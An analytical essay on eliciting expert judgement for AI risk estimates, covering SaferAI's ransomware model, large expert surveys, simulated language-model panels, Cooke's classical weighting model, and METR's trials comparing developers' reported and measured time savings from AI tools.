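Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason, so an expert had to produce 200 numbers in the first round and reconsider them all in the second. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the work takes up to a month, part-time, for a single model.

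The experts also received advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, ran the online discussion and pressed the experts for their reasons.

The procedure departed from the advice of Hemming and colleagues in a few ways. They recommend 10 to 20 experts and no more than 20 to 30 questions per group. They also recommend withholding background data until after the first round, because experts anchor on it. SaferAI's team supplied its own estimates of ransomware without AI from the start. It had little choice, since the experts were estimating a change from that baseline, but any error in the baseline probably carried over into their answers.

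For each answer, the experts drew on what they knew from their work about how criminal groups operate and how small companies defend themselves. They also had to infer what an AI system that solves a given puzzle could do for a criminal, and nobody had experience of that at the higher levels.

### Where the experts disagreed

The summary of the discussion shows the kind of knowledge that went into the numbers. These are some of the arguments about the less technical factors:

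| Factor | Why AI might raise it | Why AI might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | New groups could start up without joining an established operation | The hardest part is being accepted by an established operation, one of which asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin |
| Attacks per group each year | Technical preparation takes up most of a group's time | More attacks might attract too much attention |
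| Chance that the victim pays | AI could help criminals who write poor English to persuade victims | Company policy often decides, and the police have professional negotiators |
| Size of the ransom | AI could find new ways to put pressure on victims | Groups already demand what they think a company can afford |

Some of these are facts that a practitioner would know but a computer scientist might not. The bitcoin deposit, for instance, suggests that if the main barrier is trust, better software won't bring in many new criminals. But it is one fact about one operation, and the panel still had to turn it into an estimate of the number of groups.

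The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the ransom, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. This may reflect real uncertainty about advanced AI, but the scale alone could explain part of the difference, because a probability can't exceed 100% while a number of attacks has no upper limit.

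The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the panel's average, by calculating the rank correlation between the two for each expert. A score of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened as their guesses moved away from the average, and 0 would mean no relationship. Scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A low score may be a sign of overconfidence, but an expert who confidently and correctly disagreed with the panel would also score low. Measuring calibration properly requires true values, which the team did not have.

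A few answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its value without AI. Another gave one factor the same value at all five levels of AI ability.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) later compared the panel's two rounds. The experts' score on its disagreement index fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. They moved closer together but kept most of their differences, which is roughly what IDEA is designed to allow. In the starfish exercise, the analysts could see that the second answers were also better, but nobody can tell whether that is true of the ransomware estimates.

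### From the estimates to a yearly loss

The team calculated the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of groups, the attacks per group, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Small disagreements about individual steps therefore compound. A six-step attack has a 12% chance of success if each step has a 70% chance (0.7⁶), and a 26% chance if each step has an 80% chance.

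To combine the experts' estimates, the team fitted curves to each expert's answers. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. Each expert had an equal chance of selection. The team did not use the alternative method of giving more weight to experts who did well on seed questions.

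Sampling all the factors from one expert at a time keeps that expert's estimates together. In an invented example, one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10% success rate, and another expects 300 with a 30% success rate. They expect 10 and 90 successful attacks respectively, an average of 50. Averaging each factor first would give 200 attacks with a 20% success rate, or only 40 successful attacks.

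A minority of very high values pulled up the average simulated loss with AI, which was higher than at least three-quarters of the results. One or two of the nine equally weighted experts could have caused this by giving high upper limits. The ranges also describe uncertainty about averages, such as the average ransom, rather than variation between attacks. The team warns that this makes rare, catastrophic attacks hard to capture.

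SaferAI's team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. It presents them as an illustration of what such models can do, but thinks they may help with comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. It also argues that publishing numbers lets critics see exactly which estimate they disagree with. This is an advantage over the Intelligence Rising findings, where a reader who doubts that the runner-up attacked in "quite a few games" has no figure to dispute.

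To test one part of their process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of a model's twelve baseline probabilities, along with the supporting reasons, and sent the model to an expert reviewer. He objected to all three. For example, the team had raised one probability from 50% to 85%, and he suggested about 60%. However, the test involved only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. Murray and colleagues print his comments on the three altered figures but not on the nine genuine ones, so we can't tell whether he would have objected to those as well. The test also concerned attacks without AI, about which experts have direct experience.

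A better test would compare the estimates with later events. Murray and colleagues say that one of their models predicts a substantial rise in a common form of ransomware attack once AI can solve every task in one of the benchmarks. They say firms that track cybercrime should be able to detect a rise that large. If the rise doesn't happen, the model is probably wrong. The cause of a rise would be harder to establish, because AI systems and criminal habits are changing at the same time.

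### A larger panel with broader questions

In a group of nine, one person's views can matter a great deal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) avoids this problem by drawing on 272 experts. Its first author, Alexander Saeri, also led the elicitation of the Intelligence Rising facilitators.

Saeri and his colleagues invited people from a database of conference attendees, published authors and professional referrals. They also asked participants to suggest others and let experts nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Of the whole panel, 79% came from Europe or North America.

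The study had three rounds, one a month from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. The experts never met, but between rounds they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons experts had given anonymously. They rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number rating each risk's severity ranged from 34 to 163.

For each of 24 types of risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, then assuming they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks rated most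 severe.

| Risk | Current practices continue | Practical efforts to reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under current practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Even with practical efforts, none fell below 5%.

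Financial losses alone could meet the definition behind the 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, so the figure isn't simply the chance of a million deaths. SaferAI's team cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. AI would need to account for only a modest share of that over five years to pass $100 billion, while no cyberattack has ever killed close to a million people. The published average doesn't show whether the experts had deaths or financial losses in mind.

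The study also gives a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for this risk, which indicates how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't mean that the true probability is 95% likely to lie in that range, because a larger panel reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of shared opinions. People who specialise in AI risk and volunteer to rate the risks they know best probably share some opinions about those risks. Saeri and his colleagues acknowledge this, and cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They describe the percentages as summaries of the experts' beliefs.

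The experts agreed most on who is vulnerable and who is responsible for acting. The team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% chose the median itself. The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where their median rating for a group was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". They mostly saw users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible.

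The experts disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was. The team set no consensus rule for severity and reports that experts differed sharply over how many points to give the highest level. When each expert named three main concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

The ransomware panel was smaller, but it broke one kind of attack into ten factors, so a critic can reject the estimate for one factor and recalculate the result. Each expert in the larger study gave a single set of probabilities for everything from malware to autonomous weapons. Two people who both answered 20% may therefore have been thinking of entirely different events, a problem that a narrower question could fix but more experts could not.

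### Panels without people

The ransomware study relied on people's estimates for only one of its nine risk models. For the other eight, SaferAI's team instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts. One human expert then reviewed the results for implausible values. The study's broadest finding, that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine models, therefore comes mostly from a language model's estimates.

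The team could compare the language model's estimates with the human experts' on the ransomware risk model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. After these estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's figure for the added risk could be more than ten times the language model's. In two of the other risk models, AI appeared to make attacks less harmful. The team attributes this partly to the language model's narrow, symmetrical ranges, which cut off the high values that had raised the average in the baseline.

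Lorenz and Fritz propose going further and running a whole Delphi study with language models, including the role of the elicitor, who summarises the answers between rounds. The appeal is that an analyst could run such a study cheaply and as often as they wanted, whereas a human panel takes months. Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware study.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They took three benchmarks that measure how often various AI systems succeed at security tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the others. With the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the average of the other results was off by 12 to 20 points. Most of the panels' accuracy disappeared when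 the names of the AI systems and benchmarks were removed, which shows that the panels were using the information they had.

The ranges did less well, containing the true value in between 39% and 80% of cases, and Lorenz and Fritz say that readers shouldn't treat them as calibrated. This matters because a risk model's estimate of the worst outcomes depends on the ranges. Estimating a missing score from a table of similar scores is also much easier than estimating how many criminal groups will exist, so success with scores is limited evidence that the method can estimate the number of groups.

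Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with three groups of human experts. One comparison used an earlier SaferAI study in which two human panels had answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5 percentage points on average, while the human panels differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 was therefore close to only one of the panels. It differed from the second by at least 11.6 points on average, and nobody knows which panel was right.

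In the ransomware study, the simulated panels matched the human experts fairly well on probabilities but differed from them on the number of groups and attacks. In the third study, about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the panels' middle estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half those of the human experts. Adding measurements published after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's estimates by a further 11 to 28%. Human experts could also have considered the new measurements, but someone would have had to bring the experts back together.

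The most useful result came from a misread question. The ransomware questionnaire said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. When asked about the size of the ransom, most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found the error in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median. They knew to look for an error because they had the human answers, and without those the misreading might have gone unnoticed. An elicitor could still use a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before sending them to busy experts.

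A simulated panel also gives less varied answers than one might expect from its list of members. In the first round, different personas running on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by 0.5 after seeing a summary of the answers. The same persona on two different language models differed by 4.8 points, and by 4.4 after the summary. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five independent experts, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

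Language models are trained on much of what practitioners have published, and may draw on more of it than any one expert can. But they lack what practitioners have seen and nobody has written down, such as a negotiation that a victim kept quiet or a failed attack that never made the news. SaferAI's team complains that public data have this gap because attackers say little about their failures and companies have reason to hide their losses. The simulated panels differed most from the human one on the number of groups and attacks, where published data are especially sparse. The human experts may have had information there that the models lacked, or they may only have guessed differently.

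An elicitor could ask a human expert which cases an estimate was based on, and perhaps check one of them. Lorenz and Fritz gave one of the simulated experts "10 years" of experience in a security operations centre simply by writing that into its instructions. In its written reasons, this simulated expert mentions its professional role more often than the human experts mention theirs.

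## Defence engineers scored on questions with known answers

Without true values, SaferAI's team could not tell whether its ransomware experts' ranges were too narrow. In 2017, the Australian Department of Defence partly got around this problem by giving a panel of engineers and other specialists 15 seed questions, whose answers it could check, mixed in with 17 questions that nobody could answer yet. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, reports the panel's results.

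### An aircraft Australia had never flown

The department was planning to buy a type of aircraft, which the study calls the "Skua" to hide its identity, and wanted to know how many it would lose over the fleet's lifetime. Other countries had records of their losses, but Australia had never flown the Skua, so the experts had to judge how much Australian crews, weather and equipment would make its losses differ.

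All 17 questions used the same comparison. Suppose a foreign air force and Australia's fly equally large fleets of Skuas for the same period, and the foreign one loses a certain number because of inexperienced crews. All else being equal, how many would Australia lose for that reason?

The department's staff used public websites and scientific papers to write the seed questions, which covered human error, engineering failures and weather. Thirteen were about past events and two were about future weather.

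The organisers invited 113 people, and the 20 who finished ranged from principal engineers to new graduates. They followed the IDEA protocol, answering first by email and then again at a two-day workshop. The instructions told them not to open the references for the seed questions, but the questionnaire included the links, and some participants mistook them for background reading. Eleven of the 20 had seen or already knew at least one of the references, so the analysts scored only the other nine. They also dropped a seed question that duplicated another, leaving 14 seed questions.

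### Nine overconfident experts and a cautious average

The analysts used each expert's stated confidence to convert every range to a 90% range. In the first round, the typical expert's ranges contained the true answer to only five of the 14 seed questions, or 36%. If each range had independently had a 90% chance of containing the true answer, the chance of five or fewer doing so would have been about one in 800,000.

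The analysts also averaged the nine experts' probability distributions, giving each expert equal weight. The resulting ranges contained 13 of the 14 answers, more than any individual expert's ranges did.

Much of this improvement came from wider ranges. Suppose one expert is almost certain that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts reject. Averaging their distributions gives a range of roughly 0 to 11, which preserves the disagreement. In the defence study, the group's ranges were about twice as wide as the typical expert's, but its best guesses were only slightly closer to the truth.

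The discussion helped individuals more than the group. Eight of the nine experts caught more true answers in the second round, typically two or three more, but the group's count stayed at 13. The workshops had other benefits. The experts found that one of the 17 questions had two valid readings, so the organisers split it. A second facilitator's notes listed more than 200 factors that could raise or lower losses.

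Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted which experts would do well. Nine people are too few to settle this, and the best performer in the first round had not supplied this information. However, Green and Armstrong also found that experience did not help.

### Cooke's calibration score

The department also wanted to know whether giving better experts more weight would improve the result. It used the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Cooke (2016) sets out the formulas in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

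For each question, an expert gives three values and thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below them. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, the true answers of a well-calibrated expert should fall into those ranges in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Let s be the proportions actually observed over N seed questions. The mismatch between the two is

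I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄),

which is zero when they match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by bad luck. To estimate it, Cooke takes the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard statistical yardstick for such mismatches, exceeds 2NI.

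Suppose that out of ten true answers, two fall below an expert's 5% value, three in each of the middle ranges and two above the 95% value. Then s = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and

I = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.311,

so 2NI is about 6.2 and the score about 0.10. If three answers had fallen outside at each end instead of two, the score would have been about 0.002. A couple of extra surprises can therefore cost an expert nearly everything.

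Analysts commonly treat a score below 0.05 as poor. In the first round of the defence study, only one of the nine experts scored above 0.05, while the equally weighted combination of their answers scored 0.53. Low scores are normal for individual experts, and Hanea and Nane (2021) show in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that 73% of 322 experts in older studies scored below 0.05.

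Differences between respectable scores mean much less. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall below the expert's 5% value and half above the 95% value. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give identical 5% and 95% values for all ten questions. One scores 0.83, but the other scores only 0.39 because four of their middle values are exactly right, and the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the lower of the two middle ranges.

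### Information and weights

An expert could avoid surprises by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also scores information, which measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is. The analyst takes the span of everyone's answers to a question, including the true answer if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that span taken up by the expert's four ranges, then on the usual linear scale

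information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄).

On a span from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets an information score of about 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 gets about 0.23. The true answer has little effect on this score, so an expert can score well and still be badly wrong.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Suppose the expert with narrow ranges has a calibration score of 0.10 and the one with wide ranges has 0.83. Multiplying by their information scores gives about 0.12 and 0.19, so they get roughly 38% and 62% of the weight. A third expert with very narrow ranges and a calibration score of 0.0001 would get almost none. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the weighted group its best score on the seed questions.

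Cooke designed the rule so that, in the long run, experts get the best score by stating what they really believe, but ten or fifteen questions are hardly a long run. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the rule also rewards honesty on each question. It may not, because the calibration score depends only on totals. An expert who has had no surprises in nine questions could improve that score by deliberately missing the tenth, although the expert would need to know the earlier answers to do this with any confidence.

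In the first round of the defence study, weighting raised the group's combined score (calibration multiplied by information) from 0.41 to between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the version of the weights. But the analysts tested the weights on the same 14 questions they had used to set them, which makes weighting look better than it would on new questions. After the discussion, two of the four versions did worse than equal weights even on those 14 questions. The study is good evidence for asking several people instead of one, but much weaker evidence for weighting their answers.

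### Testing the weights on different questions

A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and then score the group on the others. Clemen did this with 14 past studies, holding out one question at a time. Those weights beat equal weights in nine of the studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for weighting, but they found none when they later used it on 40.

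Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, argue that hiding one question at a time biases the test against weighting experts by their record. Their example is a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert put the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, so they have equal weight and the group's forecast is 50%. If the analyst hides one of the tails, the remaining results include one more head than tails. The first expert then gets four times the weight of the second, and the group forecast gives tails only a 32% chance, even though the hidden result is a tail. Hiding a head causes the opposite error, so the test always gives more weight to the wrong expert.

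Colson and Cooke held out about a fifth of the questions in each study, repeated this for every possible selection and averaged the results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) later added more studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, bringing the total to 49, with 530 experts. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the weighted group's combined score to the equally weighted group's, averaged over the studies.

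| Test | Studies | Weighting ahead | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colson and Cooke, same questions used to set and test weights | 33 | 32 | 3.36 |
| Clemen, one question hidden at a time | 14 | 9 | Not given |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every possible split | 62 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke, every possible split | 33 | 23 | 1.32 |
| Colson and Cooke, a fifth hidden | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues, a fifth hidden | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

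More than half of the apparent gain disappears when the analysts test the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. Some advantage remains. Weighting came out ahead in 42 of 49 studies, and if it made no difference, the chance of a result at least that strong would be less than one in a million.

On the hidden questions, the weighted groups had a slightly lower average calibration score than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54), but they scored higher overall because their ranges were more informative. The ratio of 1.63 therefore doesn't mean that their forecasts were 63% more accurate. An analyst who needs a usable range may welcome the more informative ranges, but one who mainly fears a surprise could reasonably prefer equal weights.

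Individual studies also differed widely from the average. With a fifth of the questions hidden, the ratio was 7.5 in a study of flight crews' errors and 0.44 in one of surgical procedures. Weighting helped most where the panel had at least one very well-calibrated expert, which the organisers can't know in advance. The tests are also coarse, because a fifth of ten questions is only two.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the two most recent tests in the table, so independent checks matter. His data are public, but other researchers have had trouble reproducing his numbers. Cooke reports that Lin and Cheng's figures often differ widely from the published ones, and that he couldn't identify six of their 28 studies. He also found mistakes in the code of another group that had tested the method. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020)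 tried the weights on 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They found that weighting can improve a group's judgements but can't be relied on beforehand to do so.

### Is the difference between experts real?

Equal weighting makes sense if some experts score higher than others only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning each panel's answers to imaginary experts, question by question, 1,000 times per study. If the differences in score were due to luck, the real panels should have looked much like the shuffled ones.

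In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one set of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of the studies, the experts may not really differ in this ability.

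It is harder to show that this skill extends to the questions the client cares about. Colson and Cooke point out that analysts rarely learn the answers to those questions, which is why they needed experts. Cooke and colleagues concede that if something peculiar to the seed questions caused the differences, the results might not apply to other questions.

### Seed questions about AI

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the real subject and by whether the answer exists yet. The table applies their ranking to a panel like SaferAI's, with invented examples.

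| Type of seed question | Desirability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, future answer | Highest | How many small companies will report ransomware attacks next quarter? |
| Same subject, existing answer | Reasonable | What was the median ransom in an insurer's unpublished claims last year? |
| Related subject, future answer | Reasonable | What share of a hacking benchmark will the best AI model solve in three months? |
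| Related subject, existing answer | Last resort | What share of it did a particular model solve last year? |

Benchmark results are plentiful and arrive quickly, but they measure what AI systems can do, not how criminals or companies behave. People who follow AI for a living will also know many past results and could easily look up the rest, as some of the defence engineers did by mistake. Questions about the future avoid this problem, but their answers must arrive in time. In the defence study, one rainfall figure was late, so the analysts had to use the average of nearby weather stations.

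One of the defence seed questions had a true answer at the top of its possible range, and because of how the analysts adjusted values at the limits, that answer counted as a surprise for every expert. The same could happen with questions about a benchmark that AI systems have nearly solved, because benchmarks also have a maximum score.

Strategic questions often differ in form from these. An analyst may want to know whether a government will nationalise an AI company, or how China would respond if it did. The classical model normally works with quantities, and Hanea and Nane note that the version for yes-or-no events needs many more seed questions. They also see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task transfers to another, and cite two studies in which people who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. Questions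 about how rivals will respond to each other are largely about this kind of dependence.

An expert whose ranges are too narrow for the next three months will probably also make them too narrow for the next ten years, so a poor score is a good reason to doubt their long-term forecasts. A good score is less informative, because an expert can do well over three months by knowing current trends and expecting them to continue, while a ten-year forecast may depend on when those trends end. None of these studies tested whether skill carries over from months to decades.

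Scored forecasts about AI have also shown an error that weighting can do little to correct. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and subject experts estimated when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the subject experts at 8.6%. One unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but no weighting of those two averages could have produced a figure above 8.6%.

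A larger panel may not help either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' best guesses include enough extreme errors that their average may never stabilise as more experts are added. This problem is probably worst for open-ended quantities such as the number of criminal groups.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising could easily take a similar test. Before each new game, they could estimate how many turns will pass before the first attack, or how many agreements will survive to the end. Their estimates over twenty games would show how well they know the game. Testing whether they also understand governments would require questions about what real governments will do in the coming months.

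## Software developers' reports of time saved, compared with measured time

The defence engineers' seed questions were about facts that other people had recorded. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, checked what practitioners said about their own recent work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It asked 16 software developers how much time AI tools had saved them, and compared their answers with the time the work had taken. The developers thought AI had cut their time by about 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

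The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, and AI has improved greatly since. The error in the developers' memory matters more for elicitation. They made it even though they had worked on their projects for five years on average and METR was asking about events at most a few months old.

### How METR got the three figures

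The developers worked on large open-source projects. Each listed tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly decided, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task, and allowed it on 136 of the 246 tasks. The developers logged the time they actively spent on each task and usually recorded their screens.

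The remembered figure comes from a final survey, in which developers gave a single number for all their tasks. An answer of 2 meant that AI had made them twice as fast, and 0.5 meant half as fast. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after each developer's last task.

| Source | How METR obtained the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | Prediction from a description of the trial | −39% |
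| 54 machine learning experts | Prediction from a description of the trial | −38% |
| Developers, before each task | Two time estimates per task | −24% |
| Developers, at the end | One overall number each | −20% |
| Measurement | Logged times in the two randomly assigned groups | +19% |

The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, so comparing raw averages would have exaggerated the slowdown, at 34%. To correct for this, the analysts fitted the equation

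log T = α + βA + δ log F,

where T is the logged time, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI. The effect of AI is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

The logged times were also self-reported, but METR could check them against recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the logged times and 25% by the length of the recordings. So the times developers logged for individual tasks were good enough to show that their overall impression was wrong.

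### What the developers knew and what they missed

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. An elicitor could therefore have learned something useful by asking them to rank tasks, even though they were wrong about whether AI saved them time on average.

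One reason is that no developer did the same task twice, and the tasks varied so much in length that one person's experience could hardly have revealed the effect. Forecast task times averaged a little under two hours, with a standard deviation of more than an hour. A typical developer did about eight tasks with AI and seven without, so the two averages could easily differ by half an hour by chance, while a 19% slowdown on a typical task is only about 20 minutes. METR could detect the slowdown by pooling 246 tasks.

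Working with AI may also have felt faster than it was. In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output or doing nothing visible. One developer said the work "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they benefited from it in some way, even if it didn't make them faster.

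Another possibility is that the developers did more on each task when they had AI, and later judged their speed by how much they had produced. For each hour a task was forecast to take, they wrote 47% more code with AI, but the difference could be due to chance, and longer code isn't necessarily better. Developers who said AI had made their tasks grow were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against larger tasks as the explanation for the slowdown.

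### How far sixteen developers can take us

METR studied only sixteen developers and did not choose them at random. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The projects had more than a million lines of code on average, and the developers knew them so well that AI could help them little. AI slowed them most on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to most developers, or to newer AI.

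The study also had too few developers to show whether practice with the tools would have removed the slowdown. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. The one developer with more than 50 hours' Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including him brought the estimated speedup for experienced users down to roughly zero.

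These objections mostly concern the slowdown. The gap between the time developers remembered saving and the measured result is harder to dismiss, because a 20% saving lies well outside the confidence interval. The outside experts, whom METR had offered money for accurate predictions, were also too optimistic, so the error wasn't limited to these developers. But we can't tell from the trial how large the gap would be with other people or other tools.

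Developers may sometimes underestimate the time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, on a short standardised task. Participants in that trial finished 56% faster with AI but put the gain at about 35%. The confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been right. Either way, an analyst can't correct developers' reports by subtracting 40 percentage points from all of them.

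### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced the following February, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, that the trial had not produced a reliable answer. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for those 10 (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new developers (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

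The main problem was that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand.

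A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back such tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 22%, but the trial measures 5% if the developer holds back those two.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most. The assumption is reasonable because, although the same developers badly misjudged AI's average effect in the first trial, they were partly right about where it helped more.

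METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to put up with the restriction. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants told it, but it calls the trial very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

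### The 2026 survey

A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more value they produced, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

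Two of the value questions should have had matching answers. One asked how long respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The other asked what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI in the same time. Someone who answered two months to the first should have answered half to the second. The answers differed noticeably, so part of the result depends on the wording.

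For one of the value questions, METR also asked about other years. The medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The first figure is respondents' recollection of a year earlier, in the middle of the first trial. The developers in that trial had forecast a 24% saving in time, equivalent to working 1.3 times as fast (1/0.76), but METR measured them working at 0.84 times their normal speed (1/1.19). The survey respondents were different people and were judging value, so they may have been right about themselves. But their recollection is much closer to the trial developers' forecast than to METR's measurement.

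The forecast for 2027 will be hard to score. METR would like to survey the same people again, but that would only show whether they report the gain they predicted, not whether the gain was real.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suggests four possible reasons: they knew about the first trial and corrected their answers, they overcorrected, they did different work, or they had less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. It leans weakly towards the first. If that is right, telling experts about past errors before asking for their estimates could improve them. The survey can't confirm this explanation because nobody measured how much the staff actually gained.

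The other respondents may not have been typical either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

### Why "how much faster?" is not a question about memory

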